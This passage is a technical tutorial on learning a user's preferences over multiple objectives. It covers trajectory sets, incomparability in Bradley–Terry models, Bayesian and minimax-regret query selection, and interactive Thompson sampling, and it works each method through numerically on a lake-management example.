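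Recorded trajectories let the user see how a policy behaves. A trajectory is one complete run of a policy, and its return is the total reward it collects in each objective. But a stochastic policy produces many different trajectories. Shao and colleagues contrast a policy that yields either good or bad trajectories with one that always yields mediocre ones. Comparing single trajectories from the two cannot show which policy the user prefers.

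Adapting their commuting example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that driving to the airport takes 40 minutes on four days out of five and 3 hours on the fifth, when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. Driving takes 68 minutes on average, so a user who wants the shortest average journey should take the subway. But if the system shows one random drive next to one subway ride, the user will prefer the drive four times out of five. Repeating the question only strengthens the system's wrong conclusion that driving suits the user better. The mistake is to treat the user's correct answers about single journeys as answers about the policies.

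Showing the user a larger random sample of runs can still hide differences in rare events. Shao and colleagues note that on the order of log k / ε² runs will usually bring the sample averages for all k objectives within ε of their true values. For ε = 0.1, that is on the order of a hundred runs. Suppose one self-driving car crashes in 1 run out of 1,000 and another in 1 out of 10,000. With 100 runs of each, there is a 90% chance that neither sample contains a crash. A user who cares only about safety would then have no reason to choose the safer car.

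Shao and colleagues therefore show the user a weighted trajectory set. It contains at most k + 1 trajectories, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The policy must be able to produce each trajectory, and the weighted average of their returns must equal the policy's value vector. If only crashes lower the safety value, crash-free runs can't match the average of a policy that sometimes crashes, so the set must include at least one crash.

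### Why k + 1 trajectories are enough

The argument comes from Carathéodory's theorem. A policy's value vector is the average return of all its possible trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. Take any k + 2 of these trajectories, with returns μᵢ and weights pᵢ, and append a 1 to each return. This gives k + 2 vectors with k + 1 entries each, so the vectors must be linearly dependent. In other words, there are numbers xᵢ, not all zero, with

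Σ xᵢμᵢ = 0 and Σ xᵢ = 0.

Changing every weight from pᵢ to pᵢ − γxᵢ leaves the average return and the total weight unchanged for any γ. Some xᵢ are positive, so some weights shrink as γ grows from zero. The system increases γ until the first weight reaches zero, then drops that trajectory. It repeats this until only k + 1 trajectories are left.

Suppose lake policy B, with value vector (8, 6), leads to four kinds of year.

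| Return | True probability | Weight after compression |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 8) | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| (4, 8) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| (9, 3) | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| (4, 3) | 0.05 | 0 |

Here x = (1, −1, −1, 1) and γ = 0.05. The average is still (8, 6), but the year that is bad for both objectives has disappeared. Reversing the signs of x would have removed (4, 8) instead and raised the weight of the worst year to 0.2. These changes don't matter to a user with linear utility, for whom only the average counts, but they could badly mislead a user who cares about each year's outcome. The guarantee that rare accidents show up is therefore weaker than it looks.

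Listing every trajectory is also impossible in most problems. If the lake has 10 possible water levels and the policy acts monthly for a year, there can be 10¹² trajectories. Shao and colleagues avoid the list by expanding and compressing in turn:

1. For every situation and every number of remaining steps, compute the policy's expected future reward, working backwards from the end.
2. List the possible first steps with their probabilities. Value each by the reward so far plus the expected future reward, and compress the list to k + 1.
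3. Extend each remaining partial trajectory by every possible next situation, and multiply its weight by the probability of that situation. The average value does not change.
4. Compress to k + 1 again, and repeat until the trajectories reach full length.

For the lake, the system never handles more than 30 partial trajectories at once. With |S| situations and H steps, the running time grows as k⁴H|S| + kH|S|². The method needs the transition probabilities, but a learner may have only estimates of them. Linear users should give the same answers about the sets as about the policies themselves, so using the sets doesn't increase the number of queries. This result is mathematical and doesn't show how well real people judge a crash with a weight of 1 in 1,000.

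### When neither option is better

Drago and colleagues let a user who doesn't want to pick between two trajectories call them either equally good or incomparable. These two answers are easy to confuse. If two policies are equally good, adding a little irrigation to one should make the user prefer it, but the same addition may not create a preference when one policy floods the shore and the other ruins the harvest. Confusion or missing information can also make options seem incomparable, but Drago and colleagues model only conflict between objectives.

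Most systems have no such category. Mu and colleagues allow a middle label of 0.5 between the two preferences. According to Drago and colleagues, the 2017 method by Christiano and others, which much later work follows, splits a tie evenly between the two options and discards incomparable pairs. Recording conflict as a tie can mislead the system. Suppose a lake user refuses to choose between A and D, and also between A and B. If both refusals are recorded as ties, the first implies that w = 0.4375 and the second that w = 2/3, but w cannot have both values. Discarding the answers avoids this contradiction but loses the pairs where the objectives conflict most.

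Psychological research gives some support for taking refusals seriously. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Tversky and Shafir in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and a 2022 study in which people who could defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score. Let δᵢ be the first option's utility minus the second's on objective i, and let δ̄ be the average of these differences.

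| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | ½ Σ δᵢ |
| Second is better | −½ Σ δᵢ |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γ √(Σ (δᵢ − δ̄)²) + β |

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The numbers α and β set how readily the user gives the last two answers, and γ sets how sensitive the user is to conflict. With a single objective and no incomparable answers, the model reduces to an older version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. The next table uses the lake values as utilities, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, and adds an inferior policy with value vector (4, 3).

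| Pair | δ | First | Second | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and (4, 3) | (4, 3) | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| B and C | (3, −2) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| A and D | (9, −7) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The incomparability score measures how unequal the differences are, even when they all favour the same option. With two or three objectives, a suitable γ still guarantees that a clear preference is more likely than "incomparable" whenever one option dominates, but with four or more, no γ that meets the model's basic conditions can guarantee this.

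The format has a more basic limit when the objectives are known. Any two policies on a Pareto front trade one objective off against another, so a user who followed this model could call every pair of very different policies incomparable and reveal almost nothing about w. The format suits the problem Drago and colleagues study, in which the objectives' rewards are unknown, but choosing from a front still requires a user who is willing to make trade-offs.

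### Why the loss cannot be convex

A system usually fits such a model by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the user's actual answers. If the loss is convex, the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not also the global one. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can have a loss that is convex in δ for every answer and also meet three natural conditions: a preference is the most likely answer when one option is vastly better on every objective, "equal" is the most likely when δ is near zero, and "incomparable" is the most likely when the objectives conflict enormously.

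The proof assumes that such a model exists and follows δ along a line of pure conflict, such as (x, −x), from one extreme through zero to the other. It uses the fact that a convex function with finite limits at both ends of a line must be constant, because the limit at the right end prevents it from ever rising from left to right and the limit at the left end prevents it from ever falling.

- At both ends, "incomparable" is the most likely of four answers, so its probability is above 1/4 and its loss is finite. Its probability must therefore be the same number, p, along the whole line.
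- Near zero, "equal" must be more likely than p. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so p is below 1/2.
- If the probability of "equal" had a positive limit at either end, convexity would make that limit at least as high as the probability near zero, and so above p. But "incomparable" has to win at the ends. The probability of "equal" must therefore fall to zero at both.
- That leaves 1 − p at each end for the two preferences. Neither can reach p, so each is above 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses are therefore finite at both ends, and their probabilities are constant too.
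- With the other three constant, the probability of "equal" is also constant. It is zero at the ends, so it is zero everywhere, which contradicts the second step.

In the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model, only the "incomparable" answers make the loss non-convex. Discarding them would make the model easier to fit, which helps explain why this is common. If a system keeps them, it may settle on a local minimum, and the bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, the global minimum can be found by solving a finite number of convex problems. Finding it efficiently for three is still an open problem.

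## How can a system represent uncertainty about the user's utility?

Minimising a loss gives the single utility function that best fits the user's answers. After two or three answers, many other functions fit almost as well, and under some of them a different policy is best. A posterior distribution represents all of these functions, so the system can use it to decide whether it has enough answers to stop and, if not, which question would help most.

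### One update by hand

Suppose the lake system considers only five values of the irrigation weight w, all equally likely initially, and uses the logistic response model with β = 1. The user first prefers B to C, then B to A. After each answer, the system uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each weight. It multiplies that probability by the probability that a user with that weight would give that answer, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

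| w | Best policy | Before | Chance of "B over C" | After first answer | Chance of "B over A" | After second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | D | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | C | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | A | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | A | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

For w = 0.5, the first step multiplies 0.20 by 0.62 to get 0.124. The five products add up to 0.585, and 0.124 divided by 0.585 is 0.21.

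Policy A is now the most likely to be best, with probability 0.36 against 0.30 for B. But B has the highest expected utility, at 7.01, followed by C at 6.48, A at 6.04 and D at 4.96. The two criteria differ because the probability of being best doesn't reflect how much better or worse a policy is. A beats B by 0.2 or 1.4 in some cases and loses to it by 1.0, 2.2 or 3.4 in others. To keep the selection loss small, a system should therefore recommend B.

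A's lead also depends on which five weights are used. Two of them lie above 2/3, where A is best, although that range covers only a third of the scale. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the same answers make B the most likely to be best, with probability 0.39 against 0.27 for A. The mean weight is about 0.505 in both cases. With linear utility, a policy's expected utility depends only on the mean weights, so B is still recommended.

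### Two ways to store a posterior over weights

The five weights are a small example of a particle set, a list of candidate utility functions with a probability for each. Evenly spaced candidates soon become too numerous as objectives are added, so systems draw them at random. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) used 50,000 particles. After several answers, most particles have almost no probability and the few that still matter approximate the posterior poorly, so the system draws a new set from the current posterior. In the paper's simulations, reweighting the particles took less than a second, but the system needed new ones every four to eight answers, and generating them took 30 to 60 seconds, which is a long wait for a user in the middle of a session.

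Particles work with any response model and any utility function with a moderate number of parameters. They can also represent a posterior with several separate peaks, for example when the user is probably one of two quite different types.

If utility is linear, Bayesian logistic regression is usually cheaper. The difference in utility between two policies is then the preference weights multiplied by the difference between their value vectors. Under the logistic response model, learning the weights is therefore ordinary logistic regression, with differences in value vectors as inputs and the user's answers as outputs. Let dⱼ be the value vector of the preferred policy in query j minus that of the rejected one. Then

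log p(w | answers) = log p(w) + Σⱼ log σ(β w·dⱼ) + constant,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With a Gaussian prior this function has a single peak. The usual shortcut, the Laplace approximation, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the peak and takes its width from the curvature there.

In the lake example, the same two answers turn a prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3 into a Gaussian with mean 0.51 and standard deviation 0.20. Each answer adds β²s²p(1 − p) to the precision (1 divided by the variance), where s is how fast the difference in utility changes with the weight w, and p is the predicted probability of the answer. The prior has a precision of 11.1, "B over C" adds 5.8 and "B over A" adds 7.3. A comparison therefore narrows the posterior most when its outcome is hard to predict and depends strongly on the weight. The approximation wrongly puts about 1.4% of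 its probability on weights below 0 or above 1.

### Nonlinear utility with few parameters

If the user's utility isn't linear, more data won't fix a linear model. *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function* (Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2018) simulates a user whose utility is the product of two objectives, and who therefore prefers balance. Of five options, this user's favourite has values (0.4, 0.4). But an equal mixture of (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) averages (0.5, 0.5), which is higher on both objectives, so no linear weights select the favourite. A learner limited to linear utility kept losing utility, while a learner with a flexible model found the right option.

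One remedy is a different formula with as many parameters as the linear one. Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, use Chebyshev scalarization,

u(v) = minᵢ vᵢ/cᵢ,

where the cᵢ are positive and sum to 1. Only the objective that lags furthest behind its share counts. With c = (0.46, 0.54), policy E from the first section, with value vector (6, 7), scores 13.0, ahead of B at 11.1 and C at 10.9. Unlike with linear weights, every Pareto-optimal policy is the best one for some c.

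Ozaki and colleagues start from a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over positive numbers that sum to 1, and sample the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo. Besides making comparisons, the user can look at one value vector and name the objective that most needs improvement. If a lake user sees B's (8, 6) and names flood safety, then 6/c₂ < 8/c₁, so the irrigation share c₁ is below 0.57. The response model allows for errors in these requests, as it does for comparisons.

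The formula makes the strong assumption that more irrigation is worth nothing to people while flood safety lags. A common variant weakens this assumption by adding a small multiple of the sum of the ratios. The experiments don't test the assumption, because Ozaki and colleagues generated their simulated users from the same Chebyshev formula that the system was fitting.

### Gaussian processes for unknown shapes

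A Gaussian process avoids choosing a formula. It treats the utilities of any set of policies as jointly Gaussian, with a prior mean, often zero, and a kernel that sets how strongly two utilities move together. Both Zintgraf and colleagues and Roijers and colleagues use the squared exponential kernel,

k(v, v′) = exp(−‖v − v′‖² / 2θ),

which is 1 for identical value vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number θ sets how quickly it falls.

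Suppose the system divides the lake values by 10, sets θ = 0.1 and starts with an estimate of 0 for every policy. The user prefers B to C, and the response model is probit with σ = 0.1. The estimates become 0.39 for B and −0.39 for C. The estimates for A and D, which the user has not seen, also change to 0.26 and −0.30, because A is closer to B and D is closer to C. These estimates are posterior means, which have an exact formula after a single comparison. With more comparisons the posterior has no convenient form, so both groups use the Laplace approximation again, this time for the utilities instead of the weights.

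A basic Gaussian process does not assume that more of every objective is better. In the same example, a hypothetical policy with value vector (10, 10) beats B on both objectives but gets an estimate of only 0.11 because it is far from the data. The virtual comparisons of Zintgraf and colleagues correct the most obvious errors of this kind, and their temporary linear prior mean makes the early estimates rise with every objective, but neither guarantees that the fitted function rises everywhere. Roijers and colleagues enforce monotonicity outside the model by removing dominated options before maximising utility and by never asking the user to compare two options when one dominates the other. Ozaki and colleagues point to a version of the Gaussian process with monotonicity built in.

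Because a Gaussian process is more flexible than a Chebyshev formula, Ozaki and colleagues expect it to need more answers before it is accurate. It therefore suits problems with few objectives and a user whose preferences have bends or thresholds that nobody can describe in advance. With ten objectives and time for only eight questions, a linear model will probably do better even if it is somewhat wrong.

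### Which question next?

Any of these posteriors can guide the choice of query, and there are four common rules for doing so.

Posterior sampling draws two utility functions at random from the posterior and finds the best policy under each. The system asks the user to compare the two policies only if they differ. Roijers and colleagues use this rule in a bandit algorithm that also samples the options' uncertain rewards. Posterior sampling needs little computation and asks questions less often as the posterior narrows.

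Expected improvement looks for a policy that might beat the current favourite x*:

EI(x) = E[max(u(x) − u(x*), 0)].

If the favourite's utility is treated as known and the utility of x is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, this becomes

EI(x) = (μ − u(x*))Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (μ − u(x*))/s,

where φ is the normal density. Heidari, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization Using ParEGO*, give the matching formula for minimisation. Suppose the favourite has utility 7. A policy with mean 6.5 and standard deviation 1 has an expected improvement of 0.20, while one with mean 6.9 and standard deviation 0.2 has only 0.04. Zintgraf and colleagues use this rule to pick the next policy to show. Heidari's group uses it for a different job, to pick the next design to evaluate.

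Information gain measures how much an answer r should reduce uncertainty about the utility function:

IG = H[r] − E_w[H[r | w]].

Here H is entropy, which for a yes-or-no answer runs from 0 bits when the outcome is certain to 1 bit when both outcomes are equally likely. The first term is high when the system can't predict the answer, and the second is low when every plausible user would answer confidently. The questions that score highest are therefore those that plausible users would answer confidently but differently. Ozaki and colleagues choose their comparisons this way.

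The fourth rule asks how good the recommendation will be once the answer is in. For query q, the expected posterior utility is

EPU(q) = Σᵣ P(r) maxₓ E[u(x) | r].

Subtracting the expected utility of the current recommendation gives the expected value of information. The next table applies all four rules to the lake posterior after the two answers.

| Pair | Chance that posterior sampling asks it | Expected improvement over B | Information gain in bits | Expected posterior utility |
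|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 7.03 |
| A and C | 0.16 | – | 0.46 | 7.19 |
| A and D | 0.08 | – | 0.58 | 7.24 |
| B and C | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 7.08 |
| B and D | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 7.19 |
| C and D | 0.05 | – | 0.14 | 7.10 |

With posterior sampling, the system most often asks the user to compare A and B, which is the least useful question for the recommendation. If the user chose A, the mean weight would rise to 0.68, where A and B are almost equally good, so switching would gain very little. With expected improvement, the system compares C with B. With either information gain or expected posterior utility, it compares A with D. A and D are so different that even an inconsistent user will usually answer correctly, although the system would recommend neither of them afterwards. It would recommend B if the user preferred A, and C if the user preferred D.

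The system can also use the last rule to decide when to stop asking questions. The current recommendation is worth 7.01, so the best available question adds about 0.23 units of utility. If answering would lower the user's utility by more than that, the system should recommend B now.

### Why a precise utility function can waste questions

Information gain and expected posterior utility agree on the best question but not on the rest. Of the three pairs of neighbours on the front, comparing A with B gives the most information but the least improvement, and comparing C with D does the reverse. Suppose the system knows that w is either 0.45 or 0.6, with equal probability. B is the best policy for both weights, so no answer can improve the recommendation. But comparing A with D would still yield about 0.15 bits, so a system designed only to reduce uncertainty would keep asking questions.

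Viappiani and Boutilier make this argument against older methods that choose questions to reduce the size or entropy of the space of possible weights. Zintgraf and colleagues partly defend learning more than the utility function's maximum. They found that ranking queries captured the whole utility function better than pairwise queries did, and they believe this helped the system choose better policies to show next. Their defence is strongest early in a session, or when training may still add policies.

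Expected posterior utility can also undervalue questions because it accounts for only the next answer. If answers are very noisy, no single answer may change the recommendation, so every question gets a value of zero even though five of them together would help. In a small example with very noisy answers, Viappiani and Boutilier found several pairs with a value of zero. Planning whole sequences of questions would solve this, but they consider it impractical for all but trivial problems.

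### Good recommendations make good questions

Computing expected posterior utility is slow, because the system has to update the posterior and find a new best policy for every possible answer to every possible query. Viappiani and Boutilier found a shortcut by way of a different problem. Suppose the system will show the user two policies and let them keep whichever they like. If the user chooses without error, a pair S is worth

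EUS(S) = E[max over x in S of u(x)],

the expected utility of selection. One might expect the best pair to recommend and the best pair to ask about to be different, since the first should contain good policies and the second should be informative. They proved that when answers are truthful, the best set to recommend is also a best query of the same size.

The proof has two steps. First, a set's value as a query is at least its value as a recommendation, because the system can always recommend the policy the user picked. Second, we can replace each option in any query with the policy the system would recommend if the user chose that option. A user who picks freely from this new set does at least as well as one who accepts the system's recommendation, so the new set's value as a recommendation is at least the old set's value as a query. Therefore, no query can be worth more than the best recommendation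 set.

In the lake example with truthful answers, A and C are the best pair both to recommend and to ask about, with an expected utility of 7.36 in each case. Asking the user to compare A with D has an expected utility of 7.30. The system would then recommend B or C, depending on the answer, and recommending B and C as a pair also has an expected utility of 7.30.

With logistic answers, the result holds only approximately. For pairs, the best recommendation set, used as a query, is worth at most about 0.28/β less than the best query. At β = 1, A and C are still the best pair to recommend, but as a query they are worth 7.19, compared with 7.24 for A and D. The difference of 0.05 is well below the bound of about 0.28.

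The practical benefit is speed. A greedy method can take the policy with the highest expected utility and then add the one that most improves the pair. With truthful answers, the resulting pair is guaranteed to have at least 75% of the best pair's value. For a database of 187 rental flats, the greedy method took 0.06 seconds and an exact search took 2.55 seconds. Simulated users with additive utilities and truthful answers found their best flat after roughly 10 to 15 pairwise queries, and the greedy method did almost as well as the exact one. However, the system started with the distribution used to generate the users' utilities, which it would not know for real people. On a housing dataset with noisier answers (β = 5), the greedy method usually found the best home but got stuck on a worse one in a few runs.

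### Minimax regret: doing without probabilities

All these rules need a prior and a response model. Minimax regret needs only the set W of utility functions that are consistent with the answers. The largest possible loss from choosing policy x is its maximum regret,

MR(x) = max over w in W, max over y, of [u(y; w) − u(x; w)],

and the system recommends the policy for which this is smallest. Regan and Boutilier describe it as a game in which the system picks a policy and an adversary then picks the utility function that makes the choice look worst.

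The system can also use the game to choose its next query, a method called the current-solution strategy. For whole policies, it compares its recommendation with the policy the adversary would have chosen. If the lake user with w = 0.5 answers truthfully, the session goes as follows.

| Latest answer | Possible w | Recommendation | Largest possible loss | Next query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | B | 3 | B or D |
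| B over D | 0.3 to 1 | B | 2 | B or A |
| B over A | 0.3 to 0.667 | B | 0.5 | B or C |
| B over C | 0.4 to 0.667 | B | 0 | None needed |

The system recommended B from the start and used three questions to prove that B was the best choice. Viappiani and Boutilier saw the same pattern in the rental data when simulated users chose among three flats at a time. The recommended flat was actually the best one after about 25 queries, but the largest possible loss reached zero only after about 35. Their theorem about recommendation sets and queries also holds for minimax regret.

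The method's main strength is that it guarantees a limit on the recommendation's loss for every utility function in W, whatever prior anyone might have chosen. However, unlikely utility functions count as much as likely ones. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with five products and two attributes in which minimax regret selects a product with attribute values (0.5, 0.3), although no weights make it the best. When all weights are equally likely, its expected utility is 0.40, while another product's is 0.55.

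Regan and Boutilier apply the criterion to Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the reward for every action in every situation may be uncertain. They ask the user whether a particular reward is at least b, where b is the midpoint of its possible range. To choose which reward to ask about, they multiply the width of each reward's range by how often the recommended or the adversary's policy takes that action in that situation, and pick the largest product. They therefore don't ask about a reward in a situation that neither policy visits, even if it is very uncertain.

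Finding the minimax policy is hard in such problems. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, speed it up by limiting the adversary to a list of policies, each of which is best for some possible reward function. If the best policy on the list is within ε of the best achievable value for every possible reward function, the calculated minimax regret is too low by at most ε. As answers rule out reward functions, the system replaces policies that can no longer be best with new ones.

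The method's weakness is that it treats every answer as correct. Suppose the lake user misreads the first question and chooses D over B, which happens with probability 0.12 under the logistic model with β = 1. The system then limits w to at most 0.3 and recommends D, with a calculated maximum loss of 0.5. The true loss is 2. If the system next asks the user to compare D with C, the user correctly chooses C, which leaves w between 0.2 and 0.3. The system then recommends C and reports a maximum loss of zero, but the true loss is 0.5.

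The system cannot detect a wrong answer from the user's later ones. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that queries chosen by the current-solution strategy can never produce a contradiction. Either answer is consistent with at least one utility function still in W, because the adversary's policy is always the best one for some function in W, and the system would not recommend a policy that the adversary's policy beat under all of them. A Bayesian system with the five weights would also recommend C after these two answers, but it would still give w = 0.5 a probability of 0.13, so further correct answers could lead it back to B.

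## How can a system learn rewards and preferences at the same time?

Updating the weight w by hand was easy because the value vectors of A, B, C and D were given exactly. A system that is still trying out policies has only estimates of these vectors, so it has to learn them and the user's preferences at the same time. The simplest problem of this kind is the multi-objective multi-armed bandit. The system chooses from a fixed list of options, called arms after the lever of a slot machine, and each pull of an arm returns a random reward vector. The arm's value vector is the unknown mean of those rewards. Between pulls, the system may ask the user which of two value vectors is better. In the lake example, the arms are the four policies, and a pull is one year under one of them.

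Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, give the example of an ambulance service that is still learning about its deployment plans while the ambulances are on the road. A poor plan does harm while the system is learning, so they measure regret. After T pulls it is

Regret(T) = Σₜ [u(μ*) − u(μₜ)],

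where μ* is the value vector of the user's best arm and μₜ is that of the arm the system pulls at time t. For the lake user with w = 0.5, each year costs 1 under A, 0.5 under C and 2 under D. If the system never settles on B, regret keeps growing in a straight line. If it finds B and mostly stays with it, the curve flattens, which researchers call sub-linear regret. Regret ignores the effort of answering, so they report the number of queries separately.

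### Interactive Thompson Sampling

The Vrije Universiteit Brussel project *Multi-Objective Decision Making with Guarantees* began in 2016 with decision support, in which learning comes first and questions to the user come afterwards. The researchers expected that mixing the two phases would be particularly useful when computing time is short. In 2017 the project produced Interactive Thompson Sampling (ITS), by Diederik Roijers, Luisa Zintgraf and Ann Nowé, which mixes learning and questions in a bandit setting.

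Ordinary Thompson sampling keeps a posterior over each arm's mean reward, draws one value at random for every arm, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In the account of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a wide posterior makes the draws vary, so the system explores, and a narrow one keeps them near the best estimate, so the system uses what it knows. No parameter needs tuning. ITS adds a posterior over the user's preference weights. Each round goes as follows:

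1. Draw a value vector for every arm and a set of weights for the user. Find the arm with the highest utility under these draws.
2. Draw the value vectors and the weights again, independently, and find the best arm under the new draws.
3. Pull the arm from step 1 and use its reward vector to update the posterior over the arms.
4. If the two arms differ, ask the user to compare them and use the answer to update the posterior over the weights. If they are the same, ask nothing.

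Steps 2 and 4 use the posterior sampling rule from the last section, but the system samples the arms' values as well as the weights. Wu and Liu's *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* had already used two independent draws to choose a pair to compare, but their learner sees only which arm wins each comparison, never a reward vector.

The same researchers also proposed utility-MAP UCB, which uses only the most probable weights given the user's answers (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate). It chooses arms by their upper confidence bound (UCB), which is the estimated utility plus a bonus that shrinks as the system pulls the arm more often. The bonus makes the system try arms it knows little about, but the MAP estimate does not reflect uncertainty about the weights. ITS explores both rewards and preferences, because its weights also vary from draw to draw.

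A single estimate of the weights can also be badly wrong early on. When the researchers fitted the weights by maximum likelihood, without a prior, the first few answers could push almost all the weight onto one objective, and the system then stopped asking the user questions. A few answers rarely contradict each other, so the likelihood keeps rising as the weights become more extreme. A reasonable prior keeps the weights from becoming that extreme.

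In simulations, both algorithms came close to the regret of ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling that knew the true utility function from the start, and ITS did better than utility-MAP UCB. The rewards on each objective were independent and always 0 or 1. The results were encouraging, but the simulated users had linear utility functions, the same form the system was fitting.

### Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling

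ITS can fail when the user's utility is not linear, as in the five-armed bandit from the last section, where utility is a product of two objectives. The user's favourite arm, at (0.4, 0.4), has a utility of 1, but linear weights can select only two other arms, each with a utility of 0.56. A system that settles on either of them loses 0.44 in utility with every pull, however many questions it asks.

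Roijers and colleagues introduced Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS) at a workshop in 2018 and revised it for the 2021 paper. GUTS keeps the loop of ITS but samples utility functions from a Gaussian process posterior instead of sampling weights. It evaluates each function only at the arms' sampled value vectors. GUTS also has several ways to avoid pointless questions.

The system removes dominated arms, as described in the last section. It does this in every round, using the sampled value vectors. The 2018 version drew two sets of value vectors, as ITS does, so an arm from one set could still dominate an arm from the other, and the system had to check for dominated arms again before asking the user. The 2021 version draws only one set, so it doesn't need the second check.

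GUTS also skips a question when the rewards so far don't clearly distinguish the two arms. It uses Hotelling's T² test, a version of the t-test for vectors, and asks only if the p-value is at most 0.01. Suppose again that rewards at the lake vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 on each objective, and that the sample averages and variances match the true ones. A and D would pass the test after 7 years each, A and B after 26, and B and C after 39. The test therefore postpones questions about neighbours on the front, whose order is easy to get wrong while the estimates are poor. Hotelling's test assumes Gaussian rewards, and Roijers and colleagues advise using another test, or none, for other distributions.

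Finally, GUTS can have a cool-down, a fixed number of pulls that must pass between questions. This simulates a user who is busy or slow to answer.

### One round at the lake

Suppose the system has run each lake policy for 25 years, so each average has a standard error of 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the sampled utility functions are linear, as in ITS, and that the posterior over w is the Gaussian from the last section, with mean 0.51 and standard deviation 0.20. The system draws two values of w, 0.62 and 0.47, and one value vector for each arm.

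| Arm | Average so far | Sampled value vector | Utility at w = 0.62 | Utility at w = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9.8, 2.2) | (10.4, 1.6) | 7.06 | 5.74 |
| B | (8.1, 5.9) | (7.5, 5.4) | 6.70 | 6.39 |
| C | (5.2, 7.9) | (5.6, 8.3) | 6.63 | 7.03 |
| D | (1.3, 8.8) | (0.8, 8.1) | – | – |

C beats D on both objectives in this sample, so the system removes D for this round. A is best under one weight and C under the other, and their averages differ enough to pass Hotelling's test easily. If no cool-down is running, the system therefore asks the user to choose between (10.4, 1.6) and (5.6, 8.3).

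With w = 0.5, these are worth 6.0 and 6.95, and under the logistic response model with β = 1 the user picks C's vector with probability 0.72. If the user picks it, the posterior over w moves to a mean of about 0.44 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. The system still pulls A, because it chose that arm before asking. Suppose A returns (7.2, 4.8) that year. A's average moves to (9.7, 2.3), and the round adds 1 to the regret, since A is worth 6 to this user and B is worth 7.

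The user has compared values that no policy achieves. A's true value vector is (10, 2), and the system's best estimate was (9.8, 2.2), but it showed (10.4, 1.6). This doesn't harm the learning, because the system records the answer as a comparison of the vectors it showed. Showing such vectors fits less well with the advice of Zintgraf and colleagues to present only achievable options.

The example also shows why the 2021 version draws only one set of value vectors. Suppose w were known to be exactly 0.5. In the sample above, C would have the highest utility, 6.95. A second sample might put B at (8.8, 6.3) and C at (4.4, 7.6), giving B the highest utility, 7.55. ITS would then ask the user to compare B with C, even though the answer could provide no new information about w. With a single set, the two choices can differ only if the sampled utility functions differ. When Roijers and colleagues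 ran GUTS on the five-armed bandit with one set and with two, the regret was the same, but the single set needed fewer queries.

### Regret and questions in the tests

The benchmark in all these experiments is Thompson sampling that knows the user's true utility function. On the five-armed bandit with the product utility, GUTS stayed close to the benchmark when it could ask a question at every pull. A cool-down of 3, which allows at most one question in four pulls, raised the regret somewhat, but the regret curve still flattened.

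A second test used the same five value vectors in an organic farming scenario, where a farmer wants two species of predatory insect to control two pests. The utility is the smaller of the two insect counts, min(μ₁, μ₂), so the arm at (0.4, 0.4) is again the best. The counts follow Poisson distributions, whose variance equals their mean, so the best arm's variance on each objective is 0.4, compared with 0.005 in the first test. GUTS still had sub-linear regret over 30 trials, and it asked fewer questions than ITS even without a cool-down.

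The largest tests used random bandits with 20 arms and two objectives, with random cubic polynomials as utility functions. The simulated users' errors were small, at about 2% of the best arm's utility. In the 2021 paper, GUTS without a cool-down had only 5.8% more regret than the benchmark after 1,500 pulls. The next table gives the extra regret after 500 pulls and the number of queries as a share of the number used by GUTS without a cool-down.

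| Cool-down | Extra regret, 2018 | Queries, 2018 | Extra regret, 2021 | Queries, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 100% | – | 100% |
| 5 pulls | 29.8% | 42.8% | 18.6% | 78.9% |
| 10 pulls | 36.0% | 25.9% | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| 20 pulls | 41.2% | 14.6% | 38.8% | 45.4% |

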